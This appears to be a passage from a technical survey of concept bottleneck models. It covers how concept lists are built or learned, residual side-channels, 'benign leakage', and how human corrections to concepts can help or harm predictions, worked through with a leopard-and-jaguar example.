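The most direct source of a new concept is someone who can already tell the classes apart. Shang and colleagues compared concept lists on the bird photographs, using the same frozen image network. Two different model designs correctly identified 65.1% and 63.6% of the birds with expert-chosen attributes, compared with 59.9% for a list compiled from general-purpose sources. They conclude that the choice of concepts matters more than the model's design.

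Experts are expensive, so many designers ask a language model for concepts instead. They usually ask for the features of each class separately, which tends to produce "spotted coat" for both leopards and jaguars, so it is better to ask how the two classes differ.

Saha, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generate, Transduct, Adapt*. Their system uses CLIP, a network trained on paired images and text, rather than a CBM, to match each photograph with written descriptions of the classes. In each of 30 rounds, it finds photographs whose two most likely classes differ in probability by at most 0.1 and collects the pairs of classes that come up most often. For each pair, it gives a language model the existing descriptions of both classes and prompts it for a few new features of one that help distinguish it from the other. The system then classifies all the photographs together and fine-tunes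 CLIP on the ones it is most confident about.

For the 200 bird species, this took only about 30 pairs and less than a dollar of queries to GPT-4o. The system had no class labels, but it found sensible pairs: nine of its top ten were among the 10% that a classifier trained with labels confused most. The features themselves helped much less. These are average accuracies over five datasets of birds, cars, aircraft, flowers and food:

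| Descriptions | CLIP unchanged | CLIP fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Features of each class | 65.60% | 66.76% |
| The same, plus features for confused pairs | 65.56% | 67.52% |

Without fine-tuning, the new features made no difference. A correct description of how two gulls differ helps little if CLIP can't connect it to the picture. Even with fine-tuning, the gain was only 0.76 points, perhaps because the first set of descriptions already came from a prompt about what distinguishes each class. Many of the new features also describe habitat, which would help with wild birds but not with birds in a zoo.

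Jiang and colleagues use a language model to propose concepts for a concept-based classifier. After each round of training, their system works out which classes each concept supports. It deletes concepts that support no class, and when two concepts support the same classes about equally strongly, it deletes one of them. If some classes still lack a concept that identifies them, the language model proposes more and training repeats. This comes close to solving the table problem with learned values instead of true ones. Accuracy rose by 6% over six datasets, but that figure also includes the effect of a new way of scoring concepts.

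### Learning a concept first and naming it later

A new concept can also start as a pattern in the data. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, begin with an ordinary network, which they call the teacher, and a large pool of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round they find the images on which the bottleneck disagrees most with the teacher. They then look for features that are active in parts of those images that the teacher uses and the bottleneck ignores. Each candidate $j$ gets the score

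$$s_j = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j \rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{c}_j$ lists how active the feature is on each image and $R$ is the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts can't reproduce. The best candidate joins the list, and the next round begins.

In the big cat example, an ideal teacher gives every jaguar a probability of 1 for "jaguar", while the five concepts can only support 0.4 for any spotted cat. The remainder is $+0.6$ for each jaguar and $-0.4$ for each leopard, with the signs reversed for "leopard". A feature active on all the cats, such as a long tail, scores zero because the remainders cancel, while one active only on the 200 jaguars scores 12.

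But a patch of rainforest that appears behind every jaguar and no other cat would also score 12. The formula doesn't distinguish the animal from its background, so someone has to look at what the feature responds to. Stammer and colleagues name the features only after selecting them. They propose automated tests that edit an image and measure whether the feature responds, followed by a human check. Their method needs only a few dozen concepts, so checking them is practical. Its accuracy stayed close to the teacher's on six image datasets and two text datasets.

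Shang and colleagues name the new concepts during training. They first add a few unnamed vectors to the concept list and train them to reduce the classification error. Then they replace these one at a time with new vectors, using a penalty that pulls each new vector towards the five most similar words in a bank of nouns and adjectives. One vector ended up near "nectar" and helped separate honeybees from dragonflies. Another ended up near "rough" and separated hawthorn fruit from peaches.

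On the bird photographs, this raised accuracy from 59.9% to 62.4%, still below the 65.1% of the expert list and the 72.1% of a classifier without concepts. Shang and colleagues identify the word bank as the weak point for such fine distinctions, since ordinary words rarely capture the difference between two sparrows. The names may also be inaccurate. A photograph seldom shows nectar, so the "nectar" vector may respond to flowers instead, and it could then fail on a bee in flight.

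Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, train new concepts beside the given ones, with a penalty for resembling them or each other. The new concepts appear in explanations as "C1" and "C2", and naming them is left for later work. Accuracy depended on how many they added:

| New concepts | Moles and melanomas (Derm7pt) | Breast ultrasound (BrEaST) |
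|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 86.5% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 86.6% | 78.0% |

Adding two new concepts gave the best result on the skin lesions, but the gain of 2.3 points is not much larger than the variation between test runs. On the ultrasound images, no number of new concepts improved accuracy. A doctor also can't check or correct a new concept labeled only "C1".

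Several sets of concepts may separate the classes equally well, and only some may make sense to an expert. Brown and colleagues therefore generate many accurate models and show the expert a varied selection. For the six clusters, seven sets of three lines work, and 20 proposals included up to six of these sets. After the expert accepted one line, the method found both ways to complete the set.

The method did less well on hospital records, where the task was to flag patients with at least two abnormal vital signs. It recovered four of the five underlying concepts but never blood pressure. When breathing rate had already been accepted, it found only one or two of the other four.

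### Testing a candidate before adding it

Adding a concept doesn't always improve a classifier. In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024) set two conditions for a new concept. The model that uses it should make fewer errors than the same model without it when training data is plentiful, and fewer errors than a model that uses no concepts when data is scarce.

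They analyse a simple case in which a network describes each image by $d$ numbers, each concept is a direction in that space, and the true rule is linear. With $n$ training examples and $|C|$ concepts, the expected error is

$$R_C = \left(1 - n\,\frac{d-|C|}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right) R_0 + n\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon,$$

where $R_0$ is the error of a model without concepts and $\varepsilon$ measures the part of the true rule that the concepts miss. The first term favours a short list. The second is the price of an incomplete one, and it matters more as the number of examples grows. The formula is a better guide to direction than to size. If the list were complete and the data free of noise, a linear label predictor trained on the concept scores would make no errors once it had as many examples as concepts, but the formula still gives some.

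As predicted, in experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, lists of under 100 concepts did better with few training examples, and lists of over 200 did better with many.

To build a list of concepts, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar have GPT-4 propose them one at a time. They discard a concept if its score hardly varies between images, which would eliminate "four legs" for the big cats. They keep each remaining concept only if it reduces the error on held-out data. However, testing concepts one at a time can miss those that help only in combination. In Yeh and colleagues' odd-or-even example, the procedure would never add a first concept, because no concept helps on its own.

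They also suggest measuring how much information about the class a candidate concept adds to the existing list. "Small spots inside the rosettes" would add all of the missing 0.49 bits if it were detected perfectly. It adds only 0.26 bits with a detector that is right 90% of the time, but that is enough to remove three quarters of the errors caused by the missing concept.

### Which clinical concepts carry diagnostic information

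Dermatologists use a much larger vocabulary than the seven criteria of Derm7pt. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (October 2026), Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues measured how useful this vocabulary is for diagnosis. They combined four public datasets into 20,411 records, each with yes-or-no values for 48 concepts, such as "scale" or "nodule", and one of nine broad diagnoses. Clinicians had labelled the concepts in two of the datasets. For the other two, a language model extracted them from descriptions written mostly by experts.

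The main models predicted the diagnosis from these recorded values without seeing a picture, so detector errors could not affect their predictions. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the nine diagnoses. For each diagnosis, this is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the diagnosis than to a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Concepts available | Number | Area under the curve |
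|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 0.829 |
| Shapes | 16 | 0.711 |
| Colours | 10 | 0.690 |
| Textures | 15 | 0.661 |
| Others | 7 | 0.530 |

No single group of concepts performs nearly as well as the full list, so a list of colours would probably gain more from adding a shape than from adding another colour. Removing any one concept lowered performance only slightly, because the remaining concepts could partly compensate. Removing "brown" (hyperpigmentation) caused the largest drop, followed by plaque, papule, nodule and scale.

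Wermelinger and colleagues then removed concepts one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt performance least. They could remove 18 before the area under the curve fell significantly, but only 8 before average precision, a stricter measure, did. That leaves 30 to 40 concepts for nine diagnoses, when the theoretical minimum is 4. The order of removal doesn't show that any particular concept is useless, since a different concept might have been removed first if its substitutes had still been available.

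A list of concepts can be incomplete even if some of its concepts are unnecessary. To estimate the highest score the concepts allow, Wermelinger and colleagues fitted a model to the same records they tested it on. It scored 0.940 instead of 1, which suggests that some records with different diagnoses have the same concept values. In a separate comparison, a model using features from the images scored 0.891, against 0.856 for the concepts. Some of this gap may come from the records, because a description that doesn't mention scale counts as "no scale". The nine categories are broad, and almost three quarters of the records fall into one of them, inflammatory disease. Telling apart two specific diseases might require concepts that were unnecessary in this test.

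### When a new concept fails

A concept can separate two classes in principle but be too hard for the detector to recognise. Shang and colleagues give "amphibian" as an example of a concept too abstract for CLIP to recognise reliably. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that in a linear model, noise in the detector's scores for one concept shrinks that concept's weight and distorts the weights of the others. If the noise varies as much as the true values do, the weight falls by half. Before paying for 500 new labels, the makers of the big-cat classifier could therefore label 50 examples and check whether a detector learns anything from them.

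A generated concept may also just restate the class name. "Jaguar-patterned coat" separates the two species perfectly but explains nothing, because a user has to recognise a jaguar to check it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) removes any concept whose text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85. Together with filters for length and repetition, this reduced the average number of generated concepts per class from 26 to 17. A filter on wording can't catch every case, since "coat typical of South America's largest cat" contains no species name. A better test is whether someone who has never heard of jaguars could check the concept against a photograph.

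Scoring can cause the same problem. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, CLIP compares the image with text that contains both a class name and the concept, so a high score for "jaguar, long tail" may mean only that the animal looks like a jaguar.

Labeling is often the largest expense. Nápoles and colleagues deleted conflicting skin lesions partly because a new concept would have required labeling the whole dataset. The big cat example needs fewer new labels, because the 500 tigers have no rosettes, so their value for the new concept is known to be "no". Copying the other values from a field guide would cost almost nothing, but photographs would again get labels for features they don't show. A language model can label the photographs cheaply, but some of its labels may be made up. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how reliable each generated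 label is and uses the estimate in training.

Sometimes nobody can name the concept that separates two classes. An expert may tell two species apart at a glance without being able to explain how, or a network may separate them by a pattern that no expert has noticed. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar accept that for some tasks no list of human concepts will bring $\varepsilon$ low enough. The label predictor must then either do without the missing information or receive it through an unnamed channel.

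## Adding a channel for information without a name

A network could still learn to separate leopards from jaguars using labelled photographs, even if nobody could say how they differ. The makers of a concept-based classifier can therefore add a residual channel, a deliberate path that carries unnamed information from the image to the label predictor. Because the channel keeps this information separate, instead of mixing it into a score like "long tail" as leakage does, a user can at least see that it is there.

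Suppose the big-cat classifier gets a channel that indicates the right species for 90% of the leopards and 90% of the jaguars. It then misclassifies 50 of the 500 spotted cats, and the average cost falls from 4 to 1. An equally accurate detector for "small spots inside the rosettes" also reduces the cost to 1, but the channel needs no concept labels. However, users cannot check the channel's value against the photograph.

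### Two ways to build the channel

Mahinpei and colleagues tried the simplest design, the hybrid CBM. Its detector returns the usual concept values $\hat{c}$ and some extra numbers $z$ that have no names, and the label predictor receives both:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z).$$

Training penalises wrong concept values as before but applies no such penalty to $z$, so the class error alone determines what $z$ contains. Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the design to aircraft engines, predicting how long an engine would last from its sensor readings, with wear in the fan, compressor and turbines as concepts. Determining a component's true state requires a costly inspection, so concept lists for industrial equipment will often be short. They note that adding $z$ helps when the list is incomplete but makes the bottleneck harder to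 interpret.

The residual design in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) adds the channel after fitting the concept part and freezing it. A second linear predictor then learns from the network's internal numbers to correct the remaining errors, and the classifier adds the two sets of class scores. A user can drop the second predictor at any time to see the prediction from the concepts alone.

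*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this design on datasets where correcting concepts had helped little. The residual predictor slightly improved predictions but did not make corrections more effective. That makes sense, because correcting a concept does not change the residual predictor's contribution.

Neither design forces the channel to represent the missing concept. In their artificial task with three coordinates, Mahinpei and colleagues removed one concept and added an unnamed number. They then measured how often the number correctly ranked pairs of examples, one with the missing concept and one without. The average was 40%, below the 50% expected by chance, but results varied by about 40 points between runs. This wide spread suggests that the number tracked the concept closely in many runs, sometimes with the sign reversed. A label predictor can work with either sign, but a person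 would have to work out the number's meaning again for every trained model. In some runs, the number also carried information about the two concepts already on the list.

### How often the channel decides the answer

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much each classifier relies on the channel by running it twice. The second run replaces the channel's value with one that does not depend on the image, for instance by averaging over the values from the training set. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the predicted class stays the same.

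Without the channel, the big-cat classifier labels every spotted cat a leopard. With it, the classifier labels 210 of them jaguars, 180 correctly. The channel therefore changes 210 of the 1,000 predictions, and the score is 79%, the share that stay the same.

Accuracy can't rise by more than the share of predictions that change. The five concepts alone allow 80%, so a classifier that reaches 95% must depend on the channel for at least 15% of its answers, regardless of training. Debot and Marra add a training penalty for differences between the two runs. This can stop the channel from interfering with the classification of tigers, but reducing reliance on the channel below 15% lowers accuracy.

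The score is also less precise than they suggest. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test images, they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

A classifier may rely on its channel even if no concept is missing. Suppose the class is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The concepts determine the class, but no weighted sum of them can express the rule, so a linear label predictor has to get the answer from the channel. Debot and Marra conclude that an easy-to-read label predictor may need the channel more than a complicated one.

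### Dropping the channel at random

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) present CREAM, a method in which the designer specifies which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class. The channel supplies one extra number per class. To limit the channel, CREAM drops all of it with probability $p$ during training. Whenever the channel is missing, the label predictor can reduce its error only by using the concepts. A user can also switch the channel off after training.

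The experiments on CREAM use two versions of FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes. One version has eight concepts, which cannot separate some of the classes. For example, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops". The other version adds three concepts about seasons, which make it possible to separate all ten classes.

| Accuracy | 8 concepts | 11 concepts |
|---|---|---|
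| Linear classifier on true concepts | 60.0% | 100% |
| CREAM without the channel | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| CREAM with the channel | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary network | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The channel recovers almost all of the lost accuracy when the concept list is incomplete and adds almost nothing when it is complete. With eight concepts, the channel mostly carried information the concepts lacked. Its values varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify.

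The classifier still depends on the channel despite random dropping. Even with $p$ close to 1, CREAM stayed about as accurate as the ordinary network on the incomplete data. A classifier using only the true concepts can reach at most 60% accuracy, so roughly a third of CREAM's answers must depend on the channel.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure reliance differently, by dividing the predictive value of the concepts by the combined value of concepts and channel. They recommend keeping this ratio above 0.5 and suggest $p = 0.8$ as a starting point. When they removed groups of concepts from the bird dataset CUB, accuracy hardly changed until more than 55% of the concepts were gone. The ratio stayed above 0.5 with about 90% of the concepts removed when $p = 0.8$, but fell below 0.5 once about 40% were removed when $p = 0.1$.

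The ratio can be high even when the classifier relies entirely on the channel to separate some classes. For the big cats, the concepts supply 1 bit of information about the species. A channel that is right 90% of the time adds 0.26 bits, provided it varies at random on tigers. The ratio is then about 0.8, well above the recommended minimum, but the classifier still depends on the channel alone to tell leopards from jaguars among all 500 spotted cats.

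### Letting a correction update the channel

In CREAM and the hybrid CBM, correcting a concept doesn't change the channel's value. If the detector mistakes the pattern on a jaguar's coat for stripes, the channel's value may reflect the same mistake. If so, it will still reflect it after a zoologist corrects the concept.

Marcou and colleagues address this with the Residual Stochastic CBM. An earlier design, the stochastic CBM, treats the concept logits as jointly normally distributed, so that correcting one concept also shifts the concepts that tend to vary with it. Marcou and colleagues add the channel's logits to the same distribution. With one concept and one channel value, the channel's expected logit after a correction is

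$$\mu_r' = \mu_r + \frac{\sigma_{rc}}{\sigma_c^2}\,\big(z_c^{\text{new}} - \mu_c\big),$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_c$ are the expected logits of the channel and the concept before the correction, $\sigma_{rc}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_c^2$ is the concept's variance and $z_c^{\text{new}}$ is the corrected logit.

Suppose a jaguar stands in shadow and the detector gives "spotted coat" a logit of 0, or a probability of 0.5. The channel's logit is −1, or a probability of 0.27. If the two logits have a covariance of 0.5 and the concept's logit has a variance of 1, raising the concept's logit to 3 raises the channel's logit by 1.5, to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62.

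When a jaguar is in full view, the detector already predicts every concept with high confidence, so confirming the concepts hardly changes the channel's value. The classifier then depends on the channel's initial value being correct.

Marcou and colleagues also train the classifier to predict the right class after every listed concept has its true value, using a loss that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed. The results on their two shortened lists were as follows:

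| Accuracy before any correction | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic CBM, no channel | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual Stochastic CBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

After a simulated person corrected all 22 bird concepts, the new model's accuracy rose above 90%. A linear classifier that uses only the true values of those concepts reaches 84.9%, so the new model must combine the corrections with information from the channel.

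The extra loss mattered more as the channel grew. With 20 channel values, corrections improved the predictions even without the loss, but with 500 values, they made almost no difference unless Marcou and colleagues included it.

They did not test a version that keeps the channel fixed during corrections, so it is unclear how much updating the channel contributes. They also warn that the learned covariance within a single image may be small, so a correction would barely change the channel. The size of the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of variables. With 22 concepts and 20 channel values, it has 903 separate entries; with 22 concepts and 500 channel values, it has about 136,500.

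### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a useful classifier often needs unnamed information, which most researchers have treated as a defect to remove. This information may arrive through a separate channel or inside the concept representations. Espinosa Zarlenga calls both leakage, and considers it benign if it supplies what the concepts lack without spoiling the effect of corrections.

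The argument begins with the claim that concept lists are usually incomplete. Labels are expensive, and designers can't foresee every concept that a later task will need. Models with automatically generated concepts also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as a sign that their lists lack information. But poor detectors produce the same gap, which weakens this evidence. Some lists are also good enough, since a CBM that used ten findings from knee x-rays performed as well as an ordinary network. Still, the claim is hard to dispute for tasks with many similar classes.

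Espinosa Zarlenga then assumes that users will not give up much accuracy for interpretability, and cites user studies, including one on public attitudes. This ignores the option of abstaining. A classifier that names the tigers and abstains on spotted cats is right every time it answers. If it defers the spotted cats to a zoologist who sees the photographs, 97.5% of all answers are right, compared with 95% for the classifier with the channel. Deferring costs more only because the zoologist charges a fee. How much accuracy people would give up also depends on whether they need to check individual decisions, so a survey of the general public can't establish how much radiologists would give up.

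The next step in the argument is that if the list is incomplete and accuracy must stay high, the label predictor needs information from the image that the true concepts do not contain. This follows for a classifier that has to answer every input on its own from a fixed list, but not if the makers can add a concept or pass difficult cases to a person. For the big cats, the makers have at least these two options besides the two Espinosa Zarlenga presents, which are allowing leakage or declaring concept-based models unsuitable for most realistic settings. The argument is stronger for a system that must label millions of photographs with no expert available.

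The last step is that this extra information does no harm if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation.

### Sufficiency and localisation

To define the conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga splits the representation of each concept $i$ into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention changes and a residual part $R_i$ that it leaves alone. In a hybrid CBM, these are simply the concept's score and the unnamed channel. Let $R$ stand for all the residual parts together. Leakage is sufficient if

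$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

so the residual contains all the information about the class that is in the image but not in the true concepts. For the big cats that is 0.49 bits. A channel that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.26 bits and so falls short.

Leakage is localised if, for every concept,

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The part that a person can change must add as much information about the class, beyond everything else in the model, as the true concept adds beyond the other true concepts.

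A channel that gave the species would be sufficient but not localised. If the list treats the coat pattern as one concept, that concept alone carries 1 bit of information about the species. Once the channel has revealed the species, the coat pattern adds nothing, so the label predictor need not change its prediction when a person corrects that concept.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga uses the intervention loss, which is the class error after replacing every concept with its true value:

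$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

The proof that this works is short. After the replacement, the label predictor receives $C$ and $R$. If it is flexible enough, the lowest cross-entropy loss it can reach is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

Training can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, which depends only on the concept list and the classes. It can reduce the loss further only by increasing $I(Y; R \mid C)$, as sufficiency requires.

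No comparable proof exists for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training tends to find simple solutions, and that using the corrected value of a concept is simpler than storing the same information again in the residual. One experiment supports this hypothesis. An otherwise ordinary network learned from the class labels and the intervention loss alone, with no penalty for wrong concept values. The 22 units chosen for intervention still matched their concepts fairly well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81, where chance is 0.5.

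Whether a channel meets both conditions depends on the data used to test it. If every jaguar in the dataset stood in rainforest and every leopard on savannah, a channel that responded only to the background could meet both perfectly. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

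Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the version of CUB with 22 concepts. A hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed values, trained with the intervention loss, competed with an independently trained CBM that had no channel:

| | Hybrid CBM | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept score (area under the ROC curve) | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The channel added almost 26 points of accuracy, and the concept predictions remained nearly as good. The hybrid was also more accurate on average across tests in which a simulated person corrected increasing numbers of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga found similar patterns on four other tasks, including one with 717 kinds of scene.

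Espinosa Zarlenga next compared the weights of the label predictors, listing the five largest for each species in each model. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.45, which is not significantly more. Without the intervention loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks why anyone who calls the independent model interpretable should not call the hybrid interpretable too.

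The five largest weights don't show how much the channel contributes, because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones. They often did, since accuracy can rise by 26 points only if the two models disagree on at least 26% of the photographs. For those birds, a user who looks at the strongest concepts may see an explanation that would have led the independent model to a different species.

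Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts either. The second point seems to confuse the prediction with the true class. When a hard CBM calls a jaguar a leopard because it has a spotted coat, the concepts fully explain the prediction, even though it is wrong. Adding a channel makes the predictions correct more often, but the concepts then never fully explain them.

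### Corrections that do harm

Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, later showed that the two conditions do not guarantee that corrections are safe. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_{\varnothing},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average class loss after correcting those concepts and $\mathcal{R}_{\varnothing}$ is the loss before any correction. The channel stays fixed. A positive value means that replacing wrong concept values with right ones made the predictions worse.

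Their theorem shows that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact. The proof uses one known concept and one missing feature, each equally likely to be yes or no. The channel records only whether the missing feature matches the *predicted* concept. The label predictor can then recover the missing feature from the channel and the predicted concept.

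Suppose that the true values of the concept and the missing feature are both yes, but the detector outputs "no" for the concept. The channel contains "different", and from "no" and "different" the label predictor correctly infers that the missing feature is yes. If a person then corrects the concept to "yes", the label predictor wrongly infers that the missing feature is no, because the channel still contains "different", which was correct only relative to the concept's old value.

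Verghese and colleagues make the harm large by setting the quantity to predict equal to the concept plus $b$ times the missing feature, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. If the detector is wrong with probability $p$, the average squared error is $p$ before the correction and $b^2 p$ after it. With $p = 0.01$ and $b = 100$, the error rises from 0.01 to 100, even though the channel is nearly sufficient, lacking only 0.08 of the 1 bit it should supply.

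The size of this harm depends on the target being a number with no upper limit. If we count only whether the answer is right, the same example shows no harm, because the prediction is wrong with probability $p$ both before and after the correction. The label predictor in the proof also never learned from corrected concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged in the original argument that the conditions can't ensure safe corrections without a suitable label predictor. The theorem proves that caveat but doesn't show how often harm occurs in trained models.

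The experiments address that question. People rarely correct every concept, while the intervention loss considers only the state in which all of them are correct. If a jaguar's coat is wrongly marked "striped" and "not spotted", correcting only the first value leaves a coat with neither pattern, which the label predictor never saw in training. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises every single correction that increases the class loss:

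$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\ 0)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Checking every possible $S$ would take too long, so the training procedure samples a few at random.

For each of the 80 sets of 50 bird attributes described earlier, they trained three hybrid CBMs with 32 unnamed values. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and called an order harmful if the average loss rose above its starting value at any point.

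| | No extra loss | Intervention loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss after all corrections | +0.0198 | −0.0019 | – |
| Largest harm along the way | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful orders | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy before correction | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The intervention loss made a full set of corrections safe on average, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this to 51.4% while barely reducing accuracy. Harm was also greater when the attributes left more of the class unexplained.

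The percentages look alarming mainly because the test counts any increase above 0.00000001 as harm. An increase of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 0.700 to 0.696. These increases are averages over all test photographs, so predictions for a few photographs could still be much worse. The "corrections" used CUB's noisy labels for individual photographs, so wrong labels may have caused some of the harm. The experiment shows that partial corrections can make predictions worse in models trained for benign leakage, but the average harm was small.

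### When the photographs change

A channel can fail more badly when the images differ from those in training. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random noise to images and let a simulated expert correct every concept. An ordinary CBM reached the same accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrections replace all of its concept values with fixed constants. A concept embedding model stayed much less accurate on the noisy images, because the several numbers it uses for each concept still carried unfamiliar information from the image even after all the corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

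Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard for classifiers. After a person corrects some concepts, a classifier should be at least as accurate as the best rule that uses only those corrected values. For spotted cats with all five concepts correct, its accuracy should be at least 60%.

MixCEM gives each concept a fixed representation plus a residual that depends on the image. It multiplies the residual by $1 - H(\hat{p}_i)$, where $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. At a probability of 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the residual, and at 0.7 only 12%. Noisy images make the detector less certain, so the model uses less of the residual when the residual is likely to be misleading. In the paper that introduced it, MixCEM improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, with and without corrections.

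This protection works only if the change affects the detector's confidence. Suppose the big-cat channel responds to the background. In the original collection, 90% of the jaguars are in rainforest and 90% of the leopards are on savannah, so the channel is right 90% of the time and the cost per spotted cat is 1. In photographs from a zoo, the background is unrelated to the species, so the channel is right only half the time. The cost per spotted cat rises to $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, which is higher than the cost of 4 for calling every spotted cat a leopard.

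The zoo photographs are sharp and show every coat in full. All five concept values are correct and the detector assigns them high confidence, so MixCEM's rule would leave such a channel almost fully open. Confirming the concepts leaves accuracy on spotted cats at 50%, below the 60% that bounded intervenability requires. The classifier won't abstain either, because it still estimates the chance of error at 0.07 or 0.14, as it did in training, and both are below the threshold of 0.2.

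If a share $s$ of the spotted cats are in zoos, the average cost is $1 + 4s$. The channel then stops being the cheaper choice at these points:

| Alternative | Cost per spotted cat | Share of zoo photographs at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the zoologist | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Abstain | 2 | 25% |
| Guess "leopard" | 4 | 75% |

A detector for "small spots inside the rosettes" could also learn to respond to rainforest. But a zoo visitor could see that the classifier reports no small spots on a jaguar that has them, and correct the value. The unnamed channel gives the visitor nothing to compare with the animal. The classifier's makers could test for reliance on the background by pasting the same cats onto different backgrounds and checking whether the predicted species changes. If it does, they can switch the channel off for zoo photographs, which brings the cost back to 4,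 or send those photographs to the zoologist at a cost of 1.5.
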